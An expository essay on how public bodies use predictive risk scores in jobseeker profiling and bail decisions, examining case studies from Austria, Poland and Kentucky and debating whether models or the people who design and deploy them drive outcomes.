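# Socio-technical accounts of algorithmic public decisions, and how agency is divided between people and machines

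## How public bodies decide with the help of predictions

Public bodies in many countries consult statistical predictions before they decide about a person. An employment office estimates how long a new client is likely to stay out of work. Before setting bail, judges in many American courts see an estimate of the chance that the defendant will miss a hearing. Agencies that pay benefits or protect children use similar estimates to choose which files to open first. The program that produces such an estimate is a predictive model, which uses past cases to calculate how likely an outcome is in a new case. Its output for one person, a number or a risk category, is the score. The score is separate from the decision, which is the act that changes a person's legal or practical position, such as a refusal or a detention.

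Busuioc (2020) observed in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* that algorithms in government usually inform human decisions rather than replace them. Critics fear that officials merely approve what the model has in effect decided. Scholars who take a socio-technical view reply that the prediction is one part of a larger procedure that people design, deploy and direct.

The best current figures on how common these systems are come from employment services. In *Trends in PES*, Jalvingh, Richardson and colleagues (2026) surveyed the 32 public employment services of the European network and found that 19 use artificial intelligence. This count only roughly shows how many services profile jobseekers, or sort them by their prospects and needs, because it includes chatbots and document recognition but excludes Croatia, whose counsellors profile with statistical support. The European Commission's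 summary of the report (2026) says 63 per cent use AI for profiling or matching, which cannot be right if only 19 of 32, or 60 per cent, use AI at all. In the United States, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count that found more than 60 per cent of the population lived where courts used risk assessment tools.

### A jobseeker's path from registration to appeal

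A 54-year-old bookkeeper loses her job and registers at a public employment office. Her case is a composite, because European services differ at almost every stage. In Norway or France she would register online, while in Romania she would have to go in person. Either way she supplies the facts, but the designers choose the questions. The designers are the civil servants or contractors who decide what the model predicts, what data it uses and what form it takes.

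The designers usually build the model from the service's own administrative records. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) uses such records from Germany, covering 274,515 jobseekers and 553,980 spells of unemployment that began between 2010 and 2015. The model often predicts long-term unemployment, which the European services define as 12 months or more without work. It finds patterns in the old cases that link age, occupation, region and work history to long spells, and applies them to the bookkeeper. Suppose her score is 0.62, meaning an estimated 62 per cent chance that she will still be out of work in a year.

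The deploying agency, the public body that uses the model, decides what follows from its scores. A score of 0.62 has no effect until the agency sets a threshold, the score at which a different treatment begins. Poland and Austria, for example, designed systems that sorted jobseekers into three groups. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* considers a planner who concentrates on a fixed share of jobseekers, written β, those with the longest expected unemployment. The same rule can be applied to risk scores. If 1,000 people register and the agency can pay for intensive help for 100 of them, β is 0.1 and the threshold is the hundredth-highest score. If that score is 0.70, the bookkeeper, at 0.62, gets no place. If the ministry then pays for 200 places and the two-hundredth-highest score is 0.58, she gets one, although neither she nor the model has changed.

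Next she meets a caseworker, whose screen may show a recommendation, which is an action the system suggests based on the score. The caseworker is the front-line official in her case, as a judge is in a defendant's. The literature still calls such officials street-level bureaucrats, a term from the political scientist Michael Lipsky. His 1980 book described them as public employees who deal with citizens directly and have substantial discretion in how they do it. Discretion is an official's legal and practical freedom to choose between outcomes. Lipsky thought it mattered a great deal, because the choices of thousands of officials add up to the policy that citizens actually receive.

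How much discretion employment counsellors keep when profiling clients depends on the country. In Norway the computer suggests a category, and a counsellor must assess and confirm it. Dutch counsellors can adjust a digital profile after talking to the client. In Croatia the counsellor does the final profiling with the help of statistics, while in Estonia the profiling is entirely digital. Germany has debated algorithmic profiling since the early 2000s, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026). Supporters hope it will be more efficient and point to studies in which algorithms predicted long-term unemployment more accurately than caseworkers did, but the German employment service still relies on its caseworkers' judgement. An override is a decision by an official that departs from a score or recommendation.

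Suppose the caseworker follows the recommendation and draws up an action plan with the bookkeeper that includes a course. The plan is the decision, and the outcome is whether the bookkeeper finds work, which depends on the course, local employers and the bookkeeper herself. Liu and colleagues insist on separating prediction, decision support, final decision and outcome, because a model can predict well without making the people it scores better off.

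If instead she gets nothing, she can complain or appeal, and a reviewer inside the agency or a court takes over the case. But Liu and colleagues point out that officials can act on a recommendation, whereas the people affected can only respond, appeal or contest. She would also have to work out where the error lies. It might be in her recorded work history, the model, the threshold or the caseworker's judgement, and a different group of people is responsible for each.

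### The worry that the model decides

Critics can accept every detail of that path and still argue that the model determines who gets what. Their strongest argument starts with time pressure. Of the 32 services, 24 told Jalvingh and colleagues that limited staff or other resources were a current challenge, 23 named larger caseloads, and 20 had lost staff over the previous two years. A caseworker with a long queue sees a jobseeker's category before meeting the jobseeker. Accepting the category may take one click, while overriding it requires a reason and leaves the caseworker open to blame if the jobseeker then does badly. In such an office, a caseworker could have full legal discretion and almost never use it. Two people in similar circumstances would then receive different help because their scores differed, and the official would have approved the plans just as readily if they had been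 swapped.

Critics suspect that the score's influence here is high, meaning that a large share of decisions would have been different had the official not seen it. If, as Lipsky argues, policy is made up of officials' choices, whoever takes over those choices takes over some of the policy. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, describe a shift from street-level to "system-level" bureaucracy, in which programmers write discretion into software and officials no longer exercise it case by case. They mean systems whose rules a programmer wrote by hand. A model that learns its patterns from data may be harder to question, since the caseworker might find nobody who can explain why the bookkeeper scored 0.62.

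Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. Busuioc describes a loop in policing in which a model wrongly marks a district as high in crime, the police send more patrols, the patrols make more arrests, and the arrests go into the data for the next model. An employment office could create a similar loop if it withheld training from people it rated as very unlikely to find work. Many of them would stay unemployed, and the records would appear to confirm the rating.

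Caseworkers had limited discretion even before agencies used predictive models. An agency without a model seldom relies on free human judgement. It ranks people by hand, using rules about categories, an alternative for which Liu and colleagues borrow the name "bureaucratic counterfactual". A fair estimate of how much discretion a model has removed has to start from that already limited level.

### From coal mines to machine learning

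The terms used in the reply come from the study of industrial work. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, dated the idea to 1949, when he and others at the Tavistock Institute in London were studying Britain's newly nationalised coal industry. The mines had more machinery than before, but productivity had not kept pace, men were leaving, and absenteeism averaged 20 per cent. Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the Institute, revisited his old colliery in South Yorkshire and reported on a seam called the Haighmoor.

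In the rest of the pit, mechanised "longwall" mining had split the work into single tasks, with one man assigned to each and supervisors coordinating them. In the Haighmoor seam, groups of miners swapped roles and shifts and largely managed themselves. Trist reported low absenteeism, few accidents and high productivity there, with more mechanisation than when small groups had last worked that way. He concluded that machinery does not determine how people must organise around it, and that researchers should study the two as one unit. He called this unit a socio-technical system and held that its results depend on how well the people and the equipment fit each other. The evidence from the Haighmoor is only suggestive, because better roof control had made a different coalface layout possible there, so the seam differed from the rest of the pit in technique as well as organisation.

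The term "socio-technical" is now used more broadly than it was at first. Trist's colleague Fred Emery wanted to reserve it for organisations that depend directly on their material equipment, and to exclude those mainly concerned with norms, power and the social order. Trist allowed for mixed forms such as prisons and hospitals, but a court or a benefits office is not an obvious candidate. A more important difference for the bookkeeper is that the miners Trist studied belonged to the groups whose work they reorganised, whereas she does not belong to the employment office.

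In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) applied sociotechnical ideas to machine learning. They named five mistakes in research that tried to make models fair by mathematical means. The one that bears most on public decisions is the framing trap, which is studying a model apart from the people and rules around it. They distinguish three frames, which differ in how much of the system a researcher examines. In the algorithmic frame, the researcher asks only how well outputs match inputs. In the data frame, the researcher also questions the choice of data and labels. In the sociotechnical frame, the researcher also examines the people and institutions that act on the output. Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness can be judged only in this last frame.

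In bail decisions, a vendor might guarantee that racial disparity will stay below some limit if the court uses the tool's thresholds. Judges, however, may follow the scores too readily, depart from them in biased ways or ignore them. Suppose a tool marks 30 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups as high risk. If judges detain all 30 in one group but release 10 of the 30 in the other, the detention rates are 30 and 20 per cent, even though the tool flagged both groups at the same rate.

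Selbst and colleagues warned researchers not to overstate what models can do, and defenders of public agencies can use the same observation to answer critics who blame models for too much.

### The reply in five steps

The following is a reconstruction from the work of several authors, who used its parts for their own purposes. None of the works named so far asserts all of it.

1. A prediction decides nothing until people attach an action to it.
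2. People chose what the model predicts, the data, the thresholds and the consequences.
3. An official can depart from the score.
4. So people and machine produce the decision together, and only the people act on intentions.
5. So the model does not drive outcomes.

A prediction alone does not determine what an agency does. A bookkeeper with a score of 0.62 could be offered a course by one office and nothing by another that only collects statistics. Rystrøm and colleagues make the related point that identical algorithms can produce different results in different organisations. But this doesn't mean that a model in daily use has no effect. Liu and colleagues, who sharply separate prediction from decision, also argue that bringing a model into an agency's procedures is itself a policy change that affects decisions and outcomes.

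People made the choices in step 2, so critics have somebody to question, though some of those choices may not have been deliberate. Selbst and colleagues note that designers often settle what stands for what in the data implicitly, as "accidents of opportunity and access to data". For example, a service that predicts long-term unemployment because its records happen to show how long people were unemployed has hardly weighed that target against the alternatives.

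Officials can depart from the score only under some arrangements. Norway gives them this power by design. Estonia's fully digital profiling leaves no room for it at that stage, though a counsellor may come in later, and European law gives people only a qualified right not to be subject to fully automated decisions. Even where officials have this power, the premise concerns what they can do, while the critics' complaint was about what they do after working through a long queue.

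Step 4 contains two claims. The first is that agency is distributed, meaning that several people and artefacts produce an action together and no single one of them does. The second is that only the humans have intentions. Busuioc similarly argues that responsibility necessarily lies with the people who supply, adopt and use a system, because algorithms have no consciousness. The two claims together don't determine whom the bookkeeper should hold to account. Rystrøm and colleagues list the official, the agency and the vendor as candidates.

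Whether the conclusion holds depends on what "drive" means. Philosophers distinguish intentional agency, which is acting on an intention, from causal agency, which is making a difference to what happens. If driving an outcome requires an intention, step 5 follows, but few critics supposed that the model had intentions. If they mean "drive" in the causal sense, as when a drought drives farmers off their land, step 4 does not refute their charge. Whether the charge is true then depends on how much influence the score has, which could be large even in an office where people hold every formal power.

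## Predictions, recommendations and decisions

The reply begins with the claim that a prediction does not become a decision until people attach an action to it. Suppose a model gives a jobseeker a 70 per cent chance of still being out of work in a year. Someone could use that prediction to recommend giving her a place on a course or to recommend spending no money on her. The decision is made only when somebody enrols her or turns her away.

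### One score, opposite decisions

Employment services draw opposite conclusions from similar scores. Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*, call the two camps doves and hawks. Doves offer training to the people at highest risk of long unemployment. Hawks regard those people as hopeless cases and withhold training for the sake of efficiency. In Flanders, Belgium, the employment service uses scores to contact the people at highest risk first. Austria planned to sort newly unemployed people into three groups: those with good prospects over the next six months, those with bad prospects over the next two years, and everyone else. It planned to concentrate its support on the third group and give only limited help to the second.

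Hawks rely on the claim that courses do little for people with the worst prospects. Risk scores can't support this claim, because they estimate how likely someone is to stay unemployed, not how much a course would change that. Zezulka and Genin simulated both policies on 2003 records of roughly 100,000 unemployed people in Switzerland and found the hawkish policy no more efficient than the dovish one. The simulation uses old data from a country with about 4 per cent unemployment, so it can't settle the question for Austria, but it suggests that hawks need evidence other than the scores they cite.

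Even when everybody agrees on the goal, the action depends on more than the prediction. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, work this out for a bank. Say the bank gains G if a borrower repays, loses L if the borrower defaults, and could earn A by investing the money elsewhere. If p is the chance of repayment, lending is worthwhile when pG − (1 − p)L is more than A, which rearranges to

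p > (L + A) / (G + L).

If the bank gains 20 when a loan is repaid, loses 80 when it isn't, and has an alternative worth 5, it should lend only to people with at least an 85 per cent chance of repaying. If it raises its interest rate so that the gain becomes 40, the threshold drops to 85/120, or about 71 per cent. The bank would then lend to an applicant with an 80 per cent chance, whom it would have refused at the old rate, provided the higher rate doesn't make her less likely to repay.

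The bank can look up G and L in its accounts, but an employment service would have to put a value on sparing a bookkeeper a year out of work, and on giving a course place to somebody who would have found a job anyway. No model supplies those values, so someone has to choose them, even if they do so by leaving last year's threshold in place.

### Putting the decision into the mathematics

Liu and colleagues want researchers to include the decision when they first formulate the problem. Developers usually work with two quantities. X is what the agency knows about a person, such as age and work history, and Y is the outcome, here whether the person is still out of work after a year. The model learns from past pairs of X and Y to estimate R(X), the risk for someone with those characteristics. The agency then acts on everyone whose R(X) is above a threshold t.

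This leaves out D, the agency's decision about each person, which may have changed Y. Liu and colleagues therefore add D and write Y(d) for the outcome that would follow if the agency took decision d. For a jobseeker, Y(1) is the outcome with a course and Y(0) is the outcome without one. Nobody observes both for the same person, so researchers have to estimate the difference from an experiment or a careful comparison of similar people.

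The extra notation distinguishes two rules that a single risk score conflates. An agency can help the people who would do worst without help, ranking them by the expected value of Y(0), or the people for whom help makes the most difference, ranking them by the expected difference between Y(0) and Y(1). Suppose a course would cut the bookkeeper's chance of long unemployment from 70 to 65 per cent and a van driver's from 50 to 30. If the course has only one place, the bookkeeper gets it under the first rule and the driver gets it under the second.

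Ranking people by risk can give a different order from ranking them by how much a service would help them. Liu and colleagues describe an American programme that required people claiming unemployment benefit to attend employment services if a model predicted a long claim. A study of the programme found that the predicted length of a claim was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. An agency might still prefer to rank by risk, because it thinks the worst-off should come first or because the effects of a service are much harder to estimate than risk. Liu and colleagues accept both reasons but want agencies to state them openly.

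Sometimes a prediction is enough. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, since umbrellas reliably keep people dry and don't affect the weather. A doctor choosing a drug needs to know how it will affect the patient. Most public decisions resemble the doctor's, so Liu and colleagues treat a predictive model as a policy intervention. Installing one changes decisions (D), which in turn change outcomes (Y). An agency therefore can't judge a model by its accuracy on old records alone. It should compare what happens to people with what would have happened without the model, as it would for a new training scheme.

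Their framework also complicates the claim that a prediction comes before any action. If half of 100 past jobseekers like the bookkeeper got a course, and 80 per cent of those without one stayed unemployed compared with 40 per cent of those with one, a model trained on all of them would predict a risk of 60 per cent. That figure describes neither group, and it would have been lower if the service had offered more courses. If the service now stops offering courses because 60 per cent looks tolerable, the true risk rises to 80 per cent. The prediction therefore depends on the service's earlier decisions, and it stays valid only while the service keeps making similar ones.

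### Bail in Kentucky

To see what a recommendation adds to a prediction, a researcher needs a place where officials had the prediction first and got the recommendation later. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found one in the bail courts of Kentucky. She places decision procedures on a range of four settings, from least to most reliant on algorithms:

1. Officials receive no information from an algorithm.
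2. Officials see predictions.
3. Officials see predictions and recommendations.
4. A rule based on the algorithm dictates the outcome.

The German employment service relies on its caseworkers' judgement, which places it in setting 1. Research that finds algorithms outperforming judges usually compares settings 1 and 4. Albright cites an estimate from such research that handing bail decisions to an algorithm could cut jail populations by 42 per cent with no change in crime. In most courts, however, a judge still decides, with or without a recommendation, and Albright wanted to know how much settings 2 and 3 differ.

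Defendants in Kentucky who can't post money bail wait for trial in jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man who spent 83 days in custody before his trial because he could not pay the $7,500 bail a Kentucky judge set in 2018. During the period Albright studied, a court employee interviewed each defendant and filled in a twelve-question checklist. A pending case added seven points, for example, and a previous felony conviction added one. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk of missing court or being rearrested, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The employee then telephoned a judge, who heard about the case and decided within minutes. The judge might hear the risk level but not the points.

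After a decade of growth in the number of prisoners, a state passed a law recommending that judges set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. The law took effect on 8 June 2011 and made no recommendation about high-risk defendants. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". The checklist used to assess risk and the cut-offs between risk levels stayed the same.

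Albright analysed about 131,000 first bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013. One provision of the law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so she dropped those offences to keep the mix of cases comparable. She calls a decision lenient if the judge required no money.

One of her methods, differences-in-differences, compares changes over time in two groups. After the law, lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points relative to those for high-risk defendants, whose recommendation had not changed. This was an increase of about half from a starting level of 31 per cent. The comparison with high-risk defendants is meant to remove the effect of anything else that was making Kentucky's judges more or less lenient at the time.

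Her other method compares only defendants near the cut-off, who are most alike. A score of 13 brought a recommendation of leniency, but a score of 14 did not. After the law, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to receive a lenient decision than those just above it. A gap of 6.5 points already existed before the law, because judges heard the first group described as "moderate" and the second as "high", and because more of the defendants above the cut-off had felony convictions. Subtracting that gap leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation, an increase of roughly 40 per cent over the 16 per cent rate of lenient decisions among defendants who scored 14.

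Before June 2011 the employee could leave the risk level out of the call, but afterwards the judge had to consider it, so some judges may have been responding to a prediction they had not heard before. Albright measured this effect at the border between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap in leniency there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which implies that judges already used the levels in about 80 per cent of cases. After this correction, the recommendation accounts for an increase in leniency of 4.6 to 6.2 points, which makes lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common in marginal cases.

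She checked the result on defendants who faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no risk points. Any judge could see without a label that they were low-risk. The share of lenient decisions for them still rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent.

The estimate has fallen as the paper has been revised. The March draft of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) reported 50 per cent for marginal cases, based on a gap of 7.6 points before the correction. The lower range is the better one to use, but it still depends on a short baseline, since the checklist had been in force for less than three months when the law took effect. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its exact size, because both methods and the check on obvious cases show the same direction.

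### Why judges followed the recommendation

If the recommendation only passed on information, it should not have affected judges who already knew the risk level. Albright's explanation is that it changed the consequences they faced for a mistake. When a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the error is visible, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well, so judges have a reason to be harsh. The law gave them what Albright's draft calls "reputational cover" because, as she told McKay, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

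Evidence from elections fits this account. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* finds that judges facing re-election become much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and return to normal soon afterwards. Albright's design makes it hard to argue that judges were merely learning something new about the defendants, but it doesn't distinguish well between fear of blame and other motives. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because they believe judges should respect the legislature's wishes, and others because agreeing was quicker than giving a reason.

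Judges responded differently, so defendants with the same score and recommendation could get different decisions depending on which judge took the call. In the 2024 draft, Albright found that Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with the same score, mainly because judges who dealt with more Black defendants were less likely to follow it.

### What the law changed and what the tool contributed

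Kentucky is close to an ideal case for defenders of the socio-technical account. Outcomes changed substantially while the model stayed the same, because of a rule that elected politicians had written. The legislature could plainly have written a different rule. Before the law, judges made lenient decisions for 32 per cent of defendants, whereas the recommendation of leniency covered 90 per cent. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 points would have matched what judges were already doing. The legislature's cut-off of 14 pushed them towards leniency, and a cut-off of 2 on the same checklist would have pushed them the other way.

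But the legislature wrote its recommendation in terms of the checklist's risk levels. Without some such scale, it would have needed another way to tell judges which nine in ten defendants it meant. Whoever drew the line between 13 and 14 points therefore helped decide whom the law would reach. Kentucky's pretrial agency had built the checklist, so its staff are among the people responsible for the effect, along with the legislators.

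The figures from the lower border are harder to reconcile with the claim that predictions do nothing on their own. Before June 2011 no defendant had a recommendation, yet judges were 7.9 points more likely to be lenient to defendants just inside the low-risk group than to those just outside it. Unless some other characteristic of defendants also changes sharply at that border, as felony convictions do at the higher one, the label "low" influenced decisions even though no legislature or agency had attached an action to it.

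A defender can correctly answer that the judges attached the action themselves, but this weakens the claim considerably. The claim was originally about deliberate policy, in which somebody decides what a score will lead to and can be asked to justify it. In these calls, each judge turned a label into a decision within minutes, under no published rule, and probably without noticing how much the label influenced them. The EU's Court of Justice has gone further and held that a score can itself be a decision in law when a lender draws strongly on it. Step 1 therefore holds if it means that some person always stands between the score and the outcome, but it doesn't follow that anybody ever chose what the score should do.

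### Whether a prediction can be unjust by itself

The philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone raise a different objection in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023). They argue that a model can be unjust because of how well it predicts for different groups, "independently of its downstream effects", and so even if no official ever acts on a score. Their test is whether the model could work better for a systematically disadvantaged group without a disproportionate loss of performance for advantaged ones. Suppose a model classifies 85 per cent of citizens correctly but only 65 per cent of non-citizens. If the designers could raise the figure for non-citizens to 75 per cent by letting the figure for citizens fall to 84, the model is unjust as it stands. If the same improvement would lower the figure for citizens by 30 points, the model presumably isn't unjust.

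Lazar and Stone observe that data and instruments tend to treat the better-off as the normal case. Their example is exam-monitoring software that works less well on darker skin, partly because cameras are set up for lighter skin. A model that reproduces such a pattern is a product of an unjust society and helps to sustain it. They consider the injustice worse when the underperformance is easy to avoid, when it has an objectionable cause, and when a powerful body endorses the model, so a state agency has more to answer for than a small contractor. The idea is related to doxastic wronging, the view that people can wrong others by what they believe about them as well as by how they treat them.

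Lazar and Stone also have practical reasons for judging a prediction separately from the decisions it leads to. If an agency justifies a decision by the prediction behind it, and then justifies the prediction by the decisions it leads to, the argument is circular. Designers who adjust a model until it produces the society they would like are also taking a choice away from voters. Lazar and Stone would have designers test a model's performance over a range of reasonable thresholds and leave the choice of threshold to whoever has the authority to make it.

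Scantamburlo and colleagues give the best reply to Lazar and Stone. They hold that fairness concerns consequences for people's lives and that a prediction "per se, has no impact". They argue that the risk tool used in some American courts does not discriminate until judges act on it. Even when the score fully determines the decision, they say, the decision's fairness depends on the rule that links it to the score. But they set aside doxastic wronging, the idea that a belief about someone can itself wrong them, as a separate question, so they do not answer Lazar and Stone's most basic premise.

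The difference between doves and hawks strengthens the reply. If a model overstates the risk for migrants, a dovish policy will give some of them courses they don't need, while a hawkish policy will deny them courses that would have helped. Better accuracy isn't always a benefit either, because it would make a hawkish service more reliable at finding the migrants it means to abandon. Zezulka and Genin conclude that policies and their effects, rather than predictions, are just or unjust. In their Swiss data, 43.6 per cent of women became long-term unemployed, against 39.7 per cent of men. When they forced the predictions to satisfy two standard measures of fairness between the sexes, the simulated policies did less to close that gap. This result counts against correcting predictions in isolation, but it doesn't refute Lazar and Stone's principle, which uses a different test.

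*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares two algorithms that seem morally different, although both track crime patterns in an unjust society and both spread their harms unevenly. It argues that the principle of predictive justice, like its rivals, cannot fully explain the difference. This would make the principle incomplete, but its authors could accept that, since they offer it as a necessary condition and concede that justice in outcomes and procedures matters more.

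Lazar and Stone could accept the first step of the socio-technical reply, that a prediction does not decide anything, and still deny that this excuses the model. Suppose an employment service finds that its scores are much less accurate for migrants and offers every migrant a course whatever their score, so that the errors do not harm them. Scantamburlo and colleagues would have little left to object to, but Lazar and Stone would still expect the designers to fix the model.

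## The choices of designers and of the agencies that deploy models

Proponents of socio-technical accounts also reply that people chose what the model predicts, which data it uses, where the thresholds lie and what follows from each score. Researchers in public administration made much the same point more than twenty years ago, but as a warning.

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes a shift to "system-level" bureaucracy, which moves discretion to the people who build the software. One of its cases is the Dutch student grant system, where officials once judged every applicant individually. They estimated the income of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes rang students to ask how they were getting on. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car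 decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education.

In the mid-1960s the department began installing computers, at first to store records and print decisions. As the machines took over more steps, the department had to turn more of its assessment into fixed rules. Bovens and Zouridis argue that large agencies of this kind eventually settle nearly all their cases by software, which leaves the most discretion with system analysts and software designers, who resemble legislators more than clerks because they write rules for everybody instead of applying them to a single applicant. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) later extended the account to agencies that use data science to direct their resources.

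The change has benefits, since a girl's grant no longer depends on an official's view of her sewing. But it also makes the reply that people made the choices less reassuring than it sounds, because they may have been people whom nobody elected and whom applicants never meet.

### Seven choices in Austria's jobseeker model

Austria's employment service announced in October 2018 that it would sort jobseekers with a statistical model built by a contractor, Synthesis GmbH. In *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020) reconstructed the model from technical papers, official reports and the service's answers to inquiries. They wrote during the model's test phase, so their evidence covers the planned system, not how caseworkers used it.

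Before anyone builds a model, someone has to define the problem. In Austria, politicians, auditors and the heads of the employment service did this. The Court of Auditors and the government were pressing the service to become more efficient while its budget stagnated and the number of jobseekers rose, so the problem became how to distribute limited money. It could have been defined differently, since the law lets the service collect data on how employers recruit, but the model used none of this data. Nearly all its variables describe the jobseeker, which makes unemployment look like a property of the person.

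Next, designers need a measurable outcome to stand in for the goal. The service wanted people in lasting jobs, but the model predicted whether someone would have at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months, and whether they would have at least 180 days within two years. A hotel worker hired for a thirteen-week season would therefore count as a short-term success. Synthesis reported that the service had chosen these periods but didn't explain why, and Austria's Ombudsman Board criticised the omission. Choosing the periods is a policy decision because it settles how stable a job has to be before the state considers its work done.

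Choices about data can be policy choices, even though they look more technical. The service reused records it already had, including social security data, and Synthesis turned them into coarse categories, with health recorded as yes or no and occupation as production or services. The model counted care obligations only for women, which the head of the service justified by saying that such duties hardly affected men's job prospects. Using sex at all is a policy decision, although the two occupation categories may have been chosen for convenience.

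Designers also have to decide which mistakes they would rather make. The service planned to give the most support to the middle group (B), and less to people with good prospects (A) or poor ones (C). Synthesis first reported that it had set the cut-offs by a formula, which maximised the sum of the shares of eventual successes and eventual failures that the model identified. The service later told the ombud for equal treatment that it had placed the cut-offs so that errors would gather in group B. Allhutter and colleagues note that the two accounts conflict. The later one describes a policy, since wrongly placing people in group B costs the service money, while those wrongly placed in group C lose help. In the subgroups that Synthesis reported, 9 to 19 per cent of the people in group C had in fact found lasting work.

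The cut-offs and what followed from them were these:

| Group | Estimated chance of work | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| A | Above 66% for at least 90 days' work within 7 months | Fewer training and employment programmes |
| B | Everyone else | The main share of spending |
| C | Below 25% for at least 180 days' work within 24 months | Fewer programmes, with supervision by an outside organisation |

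Two people with estimates of 24 and 26 per cent would have fallen into different groups, and Synthesis gave no guidance on borderline cases. The service decided what each group received. It said that in its experience expensive programmes did little to improve the hiring chances of groups A and C. It also decided that people under 25 would keep full support whatever their group.

Finally, somebody decides what the official sees and has to do. Synthesis's first paper didn't mention how caseworkers would use the scores. After public bodies began asking questions, the service said that caseworkers would tell clients their group and the factors that mattered most, and would explain any departure from that group. Synthesis's second paper then called the model a "second opinion". Instructions like the service's also affect policy, because they determine how much effort it takes to override the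 model.

The system never reached national use. It was due to start at the beginning of 2021, but Austria's data protection authority stopped it in August 2020, partly because it saw no sufficient legal basis. According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the service had to delete everything it had developed and lost nearly all of the roughly 2.5 million euros invested. More than five years after the ban, the Federal Administrative Court annulled it. Johannes Kopf, the head of the service, said it would not revive the system because too much time had passed and people would now probably use AI instead of regression calculations.

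### How Poland's tool departed from the law

Austria's documents record the choices made but little of the discussion behind them. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) draws on internal ministry papers and interviews with twelve people who had worked on Poland's profiling tool or the legislation. Polish employment offices used the tool from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles. People in profile I could use job placement and, if justified, some other services. Those in profile II had access to the full range of programmes, subject to funding, and had the heaviest obligations. Those in profile III had no duty to look for work and no right to any regular programme.

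The tool consisted of 24 questions. Eight drew on existing records, and a clerk asked the jobseeker the other sixteen. Each answer added 0 to 8 points to a total for either "distance from the labour market" or "readiness" to return to it. A hidden formula weighted the two totals and compared the result with fixed cut-offs. The tool produced a score and a recommendation, but it was not a predictive model, because people had chosen all the points, weights and cut-offs without estimating from past cases how likely anyone was to find work.

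The statute required employment offices to assign profiles so that help was "appropriate" to a person's "needs". A ministerial regulation listed fifteen factors without weights, for officials to weigh case by case. The questionnaire replaced this judgement with fixed answers. The regulation referred to a person's "reasons" for registering, in the plural, but the questionnaire accepted only one main reason. It measured readiness to adapt by what people said they would do to improve their chances. The answers that counted in their favour included working without a contract, although the Labour Code requires a written one, and moving house or working abroad, which the law didn't require. People who insisted on their legal rights could therefore look less willing to work.

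The largest departure was in the formula. The ministry tuned it on pilot data until about 20 per cent of people fell into profile I, 60 per cent into profile II and 20 per cent into profile III. A person's profile therefore depended on a quota as well as on their own answers. In 2015 the ministry quietly changed the proportions to 15, 70 and 15 per cent without consulting parliament or the public. It estimated that the change would affect the classification of more than a tenth of the unemployed, "a group of hundreds of thousands of people".

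Part of the mismatch arose because the designers developed the first version of the tool before the law was passed. Work began in June 2012, and a version with scored answers existed by the end of January 2013, but Parliament didn't pass the statute until March 2014. One participant recalled that the team hadn't seen even an outline of the law, because it was "top secret". Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur conclude that the tool probably shaped the legal criteria more than the reverse.

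Their findings also correct Bovens and Zouridis's account of who gains discretion. In Poland, ministry staff designed the tool with managers and clerks from eight employment offices, settling the points through discussion. A statistician joined later to calibrate the formula, after the others had decided its purpose. Some team members saw the tool as a way to get around laws they thought too generous. It also let the ministry ration scarce programmes without saying so. Before the reform, about 90 per cent of unemployed people belonged to legal priority groups, but in 2011 fewer than 13 per cent received any programme.

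The Polish case therefore supports the claim that people made the choices, but not the idea that those choices were open to challenge, because the ministry kept the formula secret until a court ruled that it was public information. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018, on the narrower ground that the statute itself should have specified which personal data would be processed.

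### Why the choices are hard to see

Poland's ministry hid its choices on purpose, but Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that machine learning can hide policy even when nobody intends it. Some software only applies a rule that officials have already written, such as an income limit for a benefit. Machine learning can produce the rule itself, by searching past cases for whatever best predicts an outcome. Wang and colleagues use "predictive optimization" to mean making decisions about individuals based on such predictions of their future. It appeals to policymakers because they seem to need to decide only which outcome to predict, and can leave the rest to a model optimized for accuracy. The resulting rule looks like a discovery about the world, although somebody decided that this outcome was the one that mattered.

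In one hypothetical example, an American state drops its age limit for driving licences and licenses anyone who passes a driving test and whom a model rates as a low accident risk. Neighbourhood and wealth predict accidents, so poorer teenagers get fewer licences. If the state had written the criteria by hand, a legislator would have had to propose including wealth and defend it, but with the model nobody has to.

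Designers also choose which outcome a model predicts, and this choice can be easy to miss. A court may want to know who will commit a crime, but the records show only who was arrested, and police arrest some groups more readily than others. A model can therefore predict arrests very accurately and still mislead the court about crime. Building a policy around a prediction also favours responses that fit the prediction. A court that predicts missed hearings will tend to think about whom to detain, and may never consider how to help people get to court.

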